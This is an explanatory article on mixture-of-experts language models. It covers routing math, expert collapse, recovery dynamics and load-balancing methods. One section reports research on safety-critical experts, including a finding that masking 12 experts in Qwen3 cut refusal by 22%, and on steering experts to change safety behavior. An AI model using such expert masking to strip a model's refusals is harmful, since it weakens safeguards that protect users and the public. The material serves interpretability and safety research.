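# Expert Collapse, Routing and Safety in Mixture-of-Experts Models

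## What is a mixture-of-experts model, and why might its routing matter for safety?

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each piece of input. A small component called a router scores the experts and picks which ones run. This design lets a large language model store more parameters without a matching increase in the computation it spends on each word. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, traces the idea to 1991, when Jacobs and colleagues trained several networks alongside a gate that weighted their outputs. Every network still ran on every input, so each added expert required more computation. Shazeer and colleagues (2017) later reduced the computation by running only the few experts with the highest scores.

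Many of the strongest open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for download, now use this design. On 3 December 2026 the leading one was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. By the measure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), a proprietary model had first reached its score only 93 days earlier. Anyone with the parameters and enough hardware can record which experts such a model uses and change which ones it selects.

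### From one feed-forward network to a bank of experts

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, each layer performs two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Neither step overwrites the vector *h*; each adds its result to it:

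h ← h + Attention(h, other tokens)

h ← h + FeedForward(h)

This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so a late layer can use what an early layer contributed. (Real models also rescale the vector before each step, which the formulas here leave out.)

In a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters of each layer. A mixture-of-experts model keeps the attention step and the residual stream but replaces the single feed-forward network with several feed-forward networks and a router. The feed-forward update becomes h ← h + MoE(h).

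An expert is one feed-forward network inside one layer. The name is somewhat misleading, because an expert is neither a complete model nor a specialist that engineers assigned to a subject such as law or medicine. The router selects experts again for every token at every layer. *Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026) reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 48 layers with 128 experts each and runs eight experts per layer. A single token therefore passes through 384 of the model's 6,144 experts. Experts with the same number in different layers have no built-in relation to each other.

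### How the router scores, selects and mixes

The router is usually a single matrix with one row of learned numbers, wᵢ, for each expert *i*. Multiplying that row by the token's vector gives the expert's router score, which the literature also calls a logit:

zᵢ = wᵢ · h

A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Top-k routing then keeps the set S of the k experts with the highest scores and rescales their probabilities so that the kept ones again add up to one:

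gᵢ = pᵢ / (sum of pⱼ over the experts j in S)

The layer's output is the weighted sum of what the selected experts compute:

MoE(h) = sum of gᵢ · Eᵢ(h) over the experts i in S

Some models include shared experts, which process every token regardless of what the router selects. Their outputs are added to the sum. Li writes the weights differently, applying softmax only to the selected scores, but the two versions give identical weights because the common denominator cancels.

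Suppose a layer has four experts, the router selects the two with the highest scores, and the scores for some token are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72, 1.65 and 0.37, which sum to 12.12. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives the probabilities. The router selects experts 1 and 2, whose probabilities are 0.61 and 0.22, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives mixing weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The last column repeats the calculation with expert 1 unavailable.

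| Expert | Router score | Probability | Top-2 weight | Top-2 weight without expert 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.61 | 0.73 | unavailable |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

Masking bars specified experts from selection while the model runs, which reroutes computation as well as removing it. In the example, masking expert 1 removes its contribution, more than doubles expert 2's weight, and sends expert 3 a token that it would not otherwise have received.

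This makes it harder to draw conclusions from any masking experiment. Suppose one direction in the residual stream pushes the model toward refusing a request, and that along this direction expert 1 outputs +1, expert 2 outputs 0 and expert 3 outputs −1. Normally the layer contributes +0.73. If a researcher set expert 1's output to zero and left the routing alone, the layer would contribute 0. Masking expert 1 instead causes the router to select expert 3, and the layer contributes −0.38. About a third of the total change therefore comes from expert 3, which the researcher did not alter. The changed output also enters the residual stream and feeds into the routers of later layers, so those layers may select different experts too. A fall in refusal after masking shows that the model's behavior depends on the intact routing, but does not by itself show that the missing behavior resided in the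 masked experts. One useful check is to apply the same intervention to an equal number of randomly chosen experts, as Wang and colleagues did in their work on shortening a model's reasoning.

### Load, steering and refusal

An expert's load is the share of tokens it receives. In the example, each token goes to two of the four experts, so a perfectly even load would be 50% each. In a Qwen3-30B-A3B layer, where each token goes to eight of 128 experts, it would be 6.25%. Li measures unevenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the experts' token counts divided by their mean. If 100 tokens pass through the four-expert layer and each expert receives 50 of them, the coefficient is 0. If the counts are 100, 60, 30 and 10, it is 0.68. An even load helps the hardware run efficiently but, as Li notes, does not show that the experts have learned usefully different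 things. Even use also does not happen automatically, because an expert learns nothing from tokens it does not receive, and tokens can end up concentrated on a few experts (routing collapse).

Expert steering means raising or lowering the router scores of chosen experts at run time to change a model's behavior without changing its parameters. Wang and colleagues use a simple version, which follows earlier work by Fayyaz and colleagues. They set an expert's score just above the highest in the layer to include it, or just below the lowest to exclude it. The usual softmax, selection and mixing then follow. Raising expert 4 in this way would displace expert 2 and give experts 1 and 4 weights of about 0.50 each. Lowering expert 1 would have the same effect as masking it, as long as enough other experts remain to fill the places.

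Activation steering works at a different point. It adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, or subtracts one, to change behavior:

h ← h + α · v

Here *v* is the chosen direction and α sets the strength. The method needs no experts and works equally well on dense models. In a mixture-of-experts model, the two methods affect each other. The router computes its scores from the residual stream, so adding a vector there can change which experts later layers select, and expert steering changes what the layer adds to the stream. An experiment that uses only one of the methods therefore can't easily show whether a behavior depends on which experts are selected or on the content of the stream.

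Most of the safety studies report a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. If that rate starts at 90%, a "22% drop" may mean a fall of 22 percentage points, to 68%, or a fall of 22% of the starting value, to about 70%. A model that stops refusing does not necessarily help an attacker, since a damaged model may produce nonsense, which is neither a refusal nor a usable answer. A safety-critical expert is one whose removal measurably weakens refusal or another safety behavior. Frequent use on harmful requests is not enough to make an expert safety-critical.

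### How the models differ

The models in the safety literature vary widely in how many experts they have and how few of them they use. Mixtral 8x7B comes from the French company Mistral AI, OLMoE from the Allen Institute for AI and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 are large open-weight models of 2026.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Share selected |
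|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 6.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 128 | 4 | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | 1.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 1.8% |

Experts hold most of the parameters even in Mixtral, the oldest of these models. Li reports that Mixtral has 46.7 billion parameters, of which 12.9 billion are active for each token. Since a quarter of the experts run at a time, these figures imply that roughly 45 billion parameters are in the experts. A smaller share of gpt-oss-120b is active, at 5.1 billion of 116.8 billion parameters.

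These differences affect what a count of experts means. In each layer, Mixtral's router chooses from 28 possible pairs of experts, while Qwen3-30B-A3B's router chooses from about 1.4 trillion possible sets of eight. Masking one expert removes an eighth of a layer's routed capacity in Mixtral but less than a hundredth in Qwen3, where 127 other experts could replace it. "Only a few experts" is therefore a much stronger statement about Qwen3 than about Mixtral, and a result from one model may not hold for the other.

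The newest models differ even more from those in most of the experiments. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 93 layers, one of them dense, so the model has about 82,000 routed experts in total. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware and models, also lists two shared experts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists the same 2.8 trillion total parameters as Kimi K3, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's expert layout is probably similar.

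DeepSeek's models also depart from the textbook formulas. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a larger Pro model with 61 layers and a smaller Flash model with 43 layers, each with 256 routed experts. Both models have one shared expert per layer. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026), which benchmarks AI models, ranked V4.1, an updated Flash model, and GLM-5.3 at the top of the models with released weights.

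Three of DeepSeek's changes bear on safety research:

- The router replaces softmax with the square root of a function called softplus, ln(1 + exp(z)), which compresses differences between scores. With the same rescaling as before, the example's weights of 0.73 and 0.27 would become 0.56 and 0.44.
- In the first three layers a fixed rule, called a hash function, assigns experts according to the token's identity alone. Routing in those layers cannot reveal anything about context, such as whether a request is harmful.
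- The residual stream is four times as wide as the input to each layer, so a researcher who wants to apply activation steering must first settle where in the wider stream to add the vector.

### Three safety claims

In a dense model, the parameters that safety training changes are used to compute every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router selects which experts process each token, and most of the expert parameters go unused. This selection is discrete and easy to record or alter, and researchers have based three claims on it. The first and boldest is that much of a model's refusal behavior depends on a small number of safety-critical experts, so that losing them would weaken its safeguards disproportionately. *SAFEX* (2025) reports that disabling 12 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3 lowered the refusal rate by 22%. The second claim is that an operator could steer or delete a few chosen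 experts to make a model safer without retraining it. To be useful in practice, the change would have to work on new requests and leave the model's other abilities largely intact. The third claim is that when a request pulls a model toward both helping and refusing, rival groups of experts compete for the same tokens, and an observer could detect the conflict in the router scores. Those scores do carry information about what a model is doing, since Wang and colleagues could predict from them whether a reasoning model was planning, deriving or checking. Showing a conflict between helping and refusing would take more evidence, because top-k routing makes experts compete for a limited number of places on every token, including tokens that have nothing to do with safety.

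## Why do routers come to favor a few experts?

A router's weights start out random, so its early choices have nothing to do with which expert suits which token. By chance, some experts score a little higher than others, and training can magnify that lead until a few experts process most of the tokens.

### The feedback loop

Training lowers a model's error by changing its parameters in many small steps, and the gradient gives the direction and relative size of each step. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) derives the gradients that a token produces in a mixture-of-experts layer. When the router sends a token with vector *h* to expert *i*, the gradients for the router's row wᵢ and for each row of the expert's input matrices all point along *h*, in the same or the opposite direction. Experts that the router does not select get no update from that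 token, and neither do their router rows.

The loop then runs as follows:

1. Expert 1 scores slightly higher than its rivals on many tokens, so the router sends it more of them.
2. Those tokens give expert 1 more gradient steps. Its error falls, while rarely used experts stay close to their random starting values.
3. Expert 1's output now lowers the error more than that of a less trained expert selected alongside it. The gradient therefore raises expert 1's router score on tokens like these.
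4. The higher score brings expert 1 still more tokens, and the loop returns to step 2.

An unselected expert's output never enters the computation, so the gradient carries no information about whether that expert would have done better. In designs that do not rescale the weights after selection, the expert's score still receives a weak gradient through the softmax denominator. However, *VER* (2025), a paper on vision models for robots, points out that this gradient does not depend on what the expert would have computed. The expert may therefore never be selected again, even if it could lower the error. *Robust Experts* (2025) calls this outcome a "dying expert".

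The initial lead need not be pure luck on individual tokens. Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, splits each router score into two parts, where *c* is the average vector of all tokens in a batch:

wᵢ · h = wᵢ · c + wᵢ · (h − c)

The first part is the same for every token. If the tokens' vectors share a strong common direction, an expert whose row happens to point that way gets a higher score for all of them. Hernanz found this in small language models trained with Muon, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) used to train most leading open mixture-of-experts models. Early in training, the busiest expert in the first mixture-of-experts layer averaged four to seven times its even share, although a balancing mechanism was running. Subtracting *c* from the router's input removed the overload.

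That result is also hard to explain by the loop alone. Under Muon, an expert's update has the same size however many tokens it receives, which should weaken step 2. Hernanz therefore expected more even routing than under the older optimizer AdamW, but found less even routing in the first layer. Routers come to favor a few experts because of the geometry of the inputs as well as unequal training.

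The problem persists in large models that use balancing. Hernanz collects several cases from developers' reports. In Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the load on the busiest expert of the first mixture-of-experts layer rose from 4.8 times an even share early in training to about 12 times after 12 trillion tokens, while the median layer stayed near 1.2. The developers of MiMo-V2.6 froze the router during reinforcement learning after one expert reached 16 times its even share.

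### Four conditions called collapse

Researchers use the word "collapse" for at least four conditions, and a model can have one without the others:

- Uneven total load: over a large set of tokens, a few experts receive most of the selections.
- Concentration on a single input: for a given token, the router puts nearly all its probability on one or a few experts.
- Copied experts: several experts compute nearly the same function, so it hardly matters which of them the router picks.
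- Collapsed representations: the tokens' vectors themselves become alike.

Chi and colleagues (2022) described the last condition in *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts*. They showed that the gradient passing through the router pulls each token's vector toward a combination of the router's rows. With N experts, those rows span at most N dimensions, usually far fewer than the vector has. Tokens that go to the same expert also move closer to each other, so a dominant expert makes the effect worse. *GaP-MoE* (2026) notes that "representation collapse" now also covers several ways in which experts can be too similar, which makes it easy to mistake a paper about copied experts for one about tokens' vectors.

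A router can spread the total load evenly across experts while still concentrating each token on one of them. Suppose a layer has four experts and the text contains four equally common kinds of token. For each kind, the router gives a different expert a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Every expert then has a quarter of the total load, but each token has access to little more than one expert. A balancing method based only on total load does not correct this, because the total is already balanced.

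*Multi-View Latent MoE* (2026) measured a milder version of this in a model where two "views" of the input share a pool of 256 experts. The combined load was spread as widely as if about 189 experts were used equally, but each view alone used the equivalent of only about 150.

Favoring a few experts on a single input can be the result of good routing, since a router that sends each kind of token to the expert that processes it best will also look concentrated. Concentration is harmful when it develops early, before the other experts have learned anything, and the router cannot correct it later.

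### What the common measures catch and miss

The simplest check compares each expert's load with the perfectly even load, k/N. In *Beyond Independent Optimization*, a survey of efficient models for images and text, Gor, Dave and colleagues (2026) flag any expert below that value. They warn that this is not a universal definition of collapse. The average load always equals k/N, so the check flags at least one expert whenever the load is not perfectly even.

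Other measures summarize the whole layer. Let qᵢ be expert *i*'s share of all selections. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) uses entropy, −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ, which is highest when all shares are equal. It also uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality in economics, which is zero when all shares are equal. *How to Loop MoE* (2026) gives versions of these measures scaled so that layers of different sizes can be compared.

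The four-expert layer from the introduction, whose experts receive 100, 60, 30 and 10 of 100 tokens, shows how much the measures can differ. The last column gives their values if every token went to the same two experts.

| Measure | Even load | Loads of 100, 60, 30, 10 | Two experts take every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts below k/N | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Scaled entropy | 1 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Scaled Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
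| Busiest expert's load, relative to an even share | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The busiest expert in the layer already receives every token, the maximum possible load, even though an entropy of 0.82 looks mild. Scaled entropy also never reaches zero under top-k routing, because at least k experts always run. A layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B that used the same eight of its 128 experts for every token would still score 0.43.

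Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov (2026) note in *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* that loads can look even over time while single batches are uneven. They add that groups of experts with balanced loads can still do redundant work.

Researchers detect concentration on single inputs by computing the entropy of the router's probabilities for each input and then averaging. Exponentiating the entropy gives an effective number of experts. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz (2026), in *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, measured this in a small classifier that recognizes emotions from text, speech and motion. Its router mixes seven experts without any balancing, and on a typical input it effectively used 1.88 of them. Letting the three kinds of input exchange information before they reached the router raised the number to 3.25. Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 67.8%,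 a difference well within the variation between the six runs of each version. Among the three runs of the original version with routing measurements, the most concentrated was also the most accurate. With under 5,000 recordings and so few runs, the experiment can't exclude a gain of several points, but it does show that using more experts per input is not evidence of a better model.

### A tipping point with two experts

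The feedback loop does not always win, since other forces in training pull scores back together. Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, asks when it does. The model has two experts with scores r₁ and r₂. A softmax chooses between them, with a temperature T that makes the choice sharper when it is low. Each time the router picks an expert, that expert's score gets a reinforcement of strength *a*. Meanwhile both scores decay toward zero at rate γ. If y = r₁ − r₂ is the first expert's lead, its average rate of change is

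y′ = a · tanh(y / 2T) − γ · y

The tanh term is the difference between the two experts' probabilities. For a small lead it is roughly y/2T, so reinforcement makes the lead grow at rate a/2T while decay shrinks it at rate γ. The two rates are equal at

a = 2γT

Up to this threshold, any lead shrinks away and the load returns to 50–50. Above it, the even split is unstable, so the slightest lead grows until one expert holds a lasting majority. Which expert this is depends on chance. The majority grows quickly as a rises past the threshold. With γ and T both set to 1, the threshold is 2, and the equation's resting points are splits of about 75–25 at a = 2.2 and 93–7 at a = 3.

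Above the threshold, the router's state also depends on its history. Suppose the data or the architecture now favors the neglected expert, which adds a constant push to the equation. At a = 4, the router switches only if that push exceeds about 1.07. Otherwise, the previously favored expert keeps its majority. Removing the cause of an imbalance therefore may not restore balance.

Kiselev also trained small networks. In one, a router sent each image of a handwritten digit to one of two experts, and an added bias favored one of them. A larger bias made the load more uneven and lowered accuracy when there was no balancing penalty. Adding the penalty kept the load closer to even, and accuracy did not drop in the same way. The experts had to be very small for these effects to appear, because a wide enough expert can do the whole task alone.

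The equation leaves out much of real training. An expert gets the same reinforcement whether its output was good or bad, so nothing in the model learns. For N experts the threshold becomes NγT, but this only gives the point at which an even split becomes unstable and does not predict which experts will be favored. Kiselev does not estimate *a*, γ or T for a real language model. Kiselev also notes that selecting a single expert can leave the other practically dead, which the smooth equation does not capture. Kiselev cites Mouzouni's account of phases in the expert load of real models during training, but Mouzouni has since withdrawn the measured trajectory behind it, in *Congestion or Temperature?* (2026), so the account does not support the model.

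### Why a near-zero probability recovers slowly

In *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026) treat the error itself as the driving force and ask how quickly a suppressed expert can return once it would be useful. Softmax makes this return slow because an expert's probability p changes with its score at a rate of p(1 − p). The rate is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.001.

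This factor enters twice. An expert with a tiny weight barely affects the layer's output, so the error produces only a tiny gradient on its score. The resulting small change in score then produces an even smaller change in probability. For two experts, the probability x of the suppressed one changes at the rate

x′ = 2x²(1 − x)² Δ

where Δ measures how much better it would be to shift weight to the suppressed expert than to its rival. For the same Δ, the expert gains probability about 60,000 times more slowly at x = 0.001 than at x = 0.5.

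With three or more experts there is another way back, because the suppressed expert also gains when its rivals' scores fall. The general equation is

x′ = x(1 − x)² Γ, with Γ = Λ + x(1 + Σ uₖ²) Δ

Here uₖ is rival *k*'s share of the rivals' total probability, and Δ now compares the suppressed expert with the weighted average of its rivals. The term Λ is a covariance that is positive when the rivals with the largest shares tend to be the ones whose weight it would be best to reduce. Training then lowers the leading rivals' scores, so the suppressed expert rises relative to them even if its own score hardly changes. Unlike the term with Δ, Λ has no factor of x, so it need not shrink as the suppressed expert's probability approaches zero.

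Recovery time depends on how Γ behaves for small x. Suppose Γ stays positive and within fixed multiples of x^α from a starting probability ε up to some threshold. Xu and colleagues prove that the recovery time is then of order log(1/ε) if α = 0 and ε^(−α) if α is positive. A steady positive Λ gives α = 0, while a steady Δ with Λ at zero gives α = 1.

| Behavior of Γ | Order of recovery time | ε = 10⁻³ | ε = 10⁻⁶ | Growth |
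|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | log(1/ε) | 6.9 | 13.8 | 2 times |
| α = 0.5 | ε^(−0.5) | 32 | 1,000 | 32 times |
| α = 1 | ε^(−1) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 times |

The times are in arbitrary units, not training steps, and leave out constant factors. For a threshold of 5% and Γ exactly equal to x^α, the full formula gives 4.0 and 10.9 for α = 0, and about 988 and 1,000,000 for α = 1. The contrast between the rows remains. When an expert becomes a thousand times less likely, the time it needs to return somewhat more than doubles for α = 0, because it has to climb only to 5%, but becomes about a thousand times longer for α = 1.

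The equation also links two of the senses of collapse. If all the experts are exact copies, shifting weight between them changes nothing, so Δ and Λ are both zero and no force brings the suppressed expert back. In *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing in Visual Diffusion Transformers*, Sha (2026) started close to that situation by converting a dense video model, giving each of its 30 layers two exact copies of the original feed-forward network plus a shared expert. With a plain linear router, the two copies stayed nearly identical (cosine similarity above 0.99). A more complex router avoided this, but about a third of the layers settled on a single expert, and strengthening the balancing loss did not prevent it. With a still more elaborate router, one stuck layer recovered by itself, while about nine others stayed stuck. Rounding contributed to the problem, because the low-precision number format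 turned very small updates to the experts' parameters into zeros. The experiment covers one video model with an unusual starting point, so the share of stuck layers may not carry over to language models.

The recovery times apply to plain gradient descent on the scores. AdamW divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a small gradient does not always produce a small step. Xu and colleagues show that, for two experts, an update rule with one softmax factor instead of two reduces the recovery time from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε) with the same advantage Δ.

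### Why concentration can last when every expert can learn

Whether a router should drop an expert depends on whether that expert can still change. Xu and colleagues first hold the experts fixed. In one of their examples, three experts always output the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the layer should output (0.35, −0.20). The router can only form weighted averages of the three points, which fill a triangle. The closest it can get to the target is (0.35, 0), with 65% of the weight on expert 1 and 35% on expert 2. Any weight on expert 3 would pull the output upward, away from the target, so the best possible routing for these fixed experts gives expert 3 no weight. Its probability shrinks toward zero and had fallen to 0.0016 by the end of the simulation.

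If the experts can learn, expert 3 could move to a more useful point. Xu and colleagues prove that, with a single target, squared error and freely adjustable expert outputs, every expert ends with a probability above zero. The error shrinks exponentially, so the total change in the router scores is finite however long training runs. The scores therefore settle at finite values, which softmax always turns into probabilities above zero.

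This result still allows very long periods of concentration. Let η be the experts' learning rate divided by the router's. Over any fixed period, the path with learning experts differs from the path with fixed experts by at most a constant times η. If the experts learn slowly enough, the router therefore drops expert 3 almost as if expert 3 could never improve, and any return comes later. The guaranteed minimum probability can also be tiny. In the triangle example with equal starting probabilities and η = 0.1, it is roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁷, though the actual probability may be far higher.

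An expert can also have a positive probability and still go unused. In the idealized model, every expert contributes a little to every output, so each one keeps learning. Under top-k routing, an expert with a probability of 0.1% on a token will rarely be selected, and an expert that never runs gets no gradient from the model's main task. A language model must also use the same experts for many different tokens. And the proof requires the error to go to zero, which a language model can't achieve because text is partly unpredictable.

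### Recovery in a trained Transformer

Xu and colleagues then tested recovery in an actual language model, a six-layer Transformer with 50 to 55 million parameters and eight experts per layer, two of which were selected for each token. They trained it on news text with AdamW and no balancing loss. After 29,950 steps, they chose one expert in each of the four middle layers and held its probability down for another 1,024 steps. They then adjusted each chosen expert's score so that its average probability started at 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 4%.

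From each of these states they continued training two copies of the model on identical data. One copy trained normally. In the other, they removed the part of the gradient that pushed the router rows of the suppressed expert and a leading rival apart on the category of news where the suppressed expert had been most active. They did this by replacing both experts' router gradients for that category with the average of the two. They counted an expert as recovered once its average probability was at least 5% at two consecutive checks, 64 steps apart.

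Removing the signal slowed recovery. The table shows the results after 1,024 steps, first for normal routing and then with a cap on how many tokens each expert could accept. Experts that had not recovered by then count as taking the full 1,024 steps.

| Setting | Paired runs | Mean recovery time, normal training | Added delay (95% interval) | Recovered, normal training | Recovered, signal removed |
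|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 16 | 796 steps | 44 steps (31 to 58) | 44.5% | 35.9% |
| With cap | 8 | 811 steps | 59 steps (40 to 81) | 40.6% | 32.0% |

The starting probability mattered much more than the intervention. Under normal training without a cap, 86% of the experts that started at 4% recovered, compared with 11% of those that started at 0.5%. Part of that gap is because the experts that started at 0.5% had further to go to reach 5%.

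The two copies shared their parameters, optimizer state and data, so the delay is good evidence that differences between the experts' gradients help a suppressed expert return. But the effect is modest, and the researchers chose average recovery time as their summary after seeing the recovery curves, although other thresholds also gave delays. They also did not test removing an equally large but unrelated part of the gradient, so some of the delay may come from weakening the router's updates in general.

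The experiment does not test the predicted recovery times. Its starting probabilities span only a factor of eight, far from the range between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶ where the logarithmic and power laws clearly differ. Xu and colleagues confirmed those laws only in simulations they built to satisfy the theorem's conditions, and no one has measured Γ in a large language model. The suppression was also artificial and fairly short. In a separate test, they stopped suppressing the chosen expert and continued training without adjusting its score. The expert recovered within 1,024 steps in 24 of 32 cases without a cap and in 29 of 32 with one, all without a balancing loss. A suppressed expert can thus recover on its own, at least if it was well trained before the suppression began, but an expert that lost out at the start of training has no earlier learning to draw on.

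## How is expert use kept balanced, and what does balancing cost?

A neglected expert may recover on its own, but slowly and unreliably, so developers deliberately balance expert use. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *Demons in the Detail*. The first is to keep every expert learning. The second is training speed, because developers spread a large model's experts over many processors, and a training step can't finish until the busiest processor does.

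Balancing expert use has two purposes, which require different kinds of balance. An expert needs enough tokens over the whole of training to learn, and enough in every step to keep its processor busy.

### The standard load-balancing loss

The usual method adds a penalty for each mixture-of-experts layer to the model's ordinary training error. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, write it as

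loss = α · N · Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here N is the number of experts and α sets the penalty's strength. The two factors come from a batch of T tokens:

- fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that the router sends to expert *i*. Under top-1 routing this is the expert's load. Under top-k routing, researchers usually divide the load by k so that the fractions add up to one.
- Pᵢ is the probability that the router gives expert *i*, averaged over all the tokens, including those it sends elsewhere.

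The table works the formula for four experts under top-1 routing, assuming that each expert's average probability equals its share of the tokens.

| Shares of the four experts | Σ fᵢ Pᵢ | N · Σ fᵢ Pᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.52 | 2.08 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 4 |

Multiplying by N keeps the balanced value at 1 however many experts there are. Fedus and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and chose 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without disturbing the main task. With this α, the three penalties are 0.01, 0.0208 and 0.04.

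The gradient flows only through P. A tiny change in a router score normally leaves every selection as it was, so fᵢ does not move and its gradient is zero. At the point where a selection flips, fᵢ jumps, and no gradient exists. The probabilities change smoothly, so training treats each fᵢ as a fixed number and adjusts the probabilities. For one token, the gradient on expert *j*'s score is

(α N / T) · pⱼ · (fⱼ − Σ fᵢ pᵢ)

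Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers the scores of experts whose share of tokens is above the weighted average Σ fᵢ pᵢ and raises the scores of the others. Every token contributes to this adjustment for every expert, including those the router did not select for it.

The formula also shows that the penalty pushes most weakly when collapse is most complete, for the same reason that softmax slows a neglected expert's return. Suppose the router sends every token to expert 1 but gives it a probability of only 0.26, with just under 0.25 for each of the others. The loss before α is 1.04, close to the balanced value. The low loss does little harm here, because pⱼ · (fⱼ − Σ fᵢ pᵢ) is 0.19 for expert 1 and a small change in scores will spread the tokens out again. If the router instead gives expert 1 a probability of 0.999, the loss is almost 4 but the same factor is only 0.001. The penalty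 is therefore better at preventing collapse from the start of training than at reversing it.

The loss grew out of an earlier pair of penalties. Shazeer and colleagues reported in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) that their router kept giving large weights to the same few experts, so they penalized the squared coefficient of variation of the experts' total mixing weights. Because one expert could still receive a few tokens with large weights and another many tokens with small ones, they added a second penalty for uneven token counts. GShard, a multilingual Google model from 2020 with over 600 billion parameters, used a single term of the form above, and Fedus and colleagues kept that simplification. The single term is closely related to the earlier penalties, because when Pᵢ equals fᵢ, N · Σ fᵢ Pᵢ equals 1 plus the squared coefficient of variation of the loads. In the table's second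 row, this sum is 1.08.

### Capacity limits and expert choice

A capacity limit caps the number of tokens that an expert may process in a batch. Fedus and colleagues set it to the number of tokens divided by the number of experts, times a capacity factor. Tokens over the limit skip the layer's experts, and the residual stream carries them on unchanged. With 1,000 tokens, four experts and a factor of 1.25, each expert can process 312 tokens. If the router sends 700 tokens to one expert, 388 of them exceed the limit.

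The limit caps the work on each processor but does not train the router to assign tokens differently. Fedus and colleagues therefore combined it with the loss, and their models typically dropped fewer than 1% of tokens. Tightening the limit by lowering the factor from 2 to 1 raised training speed from 860 to 1,000 examples per second, with almost no change in prediction quality. Some later training software allows uneven work instead of dropping tokens, and Qiu and colleagues used this approach.

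In expert-choice routing, each expert takes a fixed number of tokens, those with the highest scores for it, so the load is exactly even. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) points out that several experts often pick the same token while other tokens get no expert. The survey *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) counts the variable number of experts per token as an advantage, since some tokens need more processing than others.

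Expert choice, however, has a serious flaw in models that write text one token at a time. Whether an expert takes a token depends on how later tokens score, and the model hasn't written those yet. During training the later tokens are available, so the selections can reveal what comes next. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculate that nine layers with 16 experts each, and an average of two experts per token, could pass on more than 50 bits per token, when 15 bits are enough to identify one token in a vocabulary of 32,000.

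They also looked for the leak in a model with 2 billion parameters. When each expert chose from groups of 512 tokens instead of 8,192, the training error showed an abnormal drop of about 10%. The drop disappeared when they shuffled tokens between groups, which separated tokens from their useful neighbors.

### Balancing with a bias

Wang, Gao and colleagues proposed a method that avoids both the leak and the penalty. Each expert has a bias bᵢ, which starts at zero. The router selects the k experts with the highest values of sᵢ + bᵢ, where sᵢ is the score after a function such as the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The selected experts' mixing weights still come from sᵢ alone. After each batch the training program counts the tokens that every expert received and updates the biases:

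bᵢ ← bᵢ + u · sign(average count − count of expert *i*)

The program lowers an overloaded expert's bias by the fixed step u and raises an underloaded expert's bias by the same amount. It uses counts from the previous batch because counts from the current text would again leak information about later tokens.

In the introduction's four-expert example, the sigmoid turns the scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 into 0.88, 0.73, 0.62 and 0.27. With zero biases, the router selects experts 1 and 2. If expert 1 is overloaded for long enough, its bias might fall to −0.3, lowering its total to 0.58. The router would then select experts 2 and 3 for this token and mix their outputs in proportion to 0.73 and 0.62. At the recommended step size of 0.001, a bias takes 300 batches to fall that far. A smaller step slowed balancing, and a larger one made the biases fluctuate late in training.

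These biases do not guarantee balance, since Hernanz found the first layer overloaded under the Muon optimizer while they were in use. They also complicate research on routing, because the raw router scores alone do not determine which experts run.

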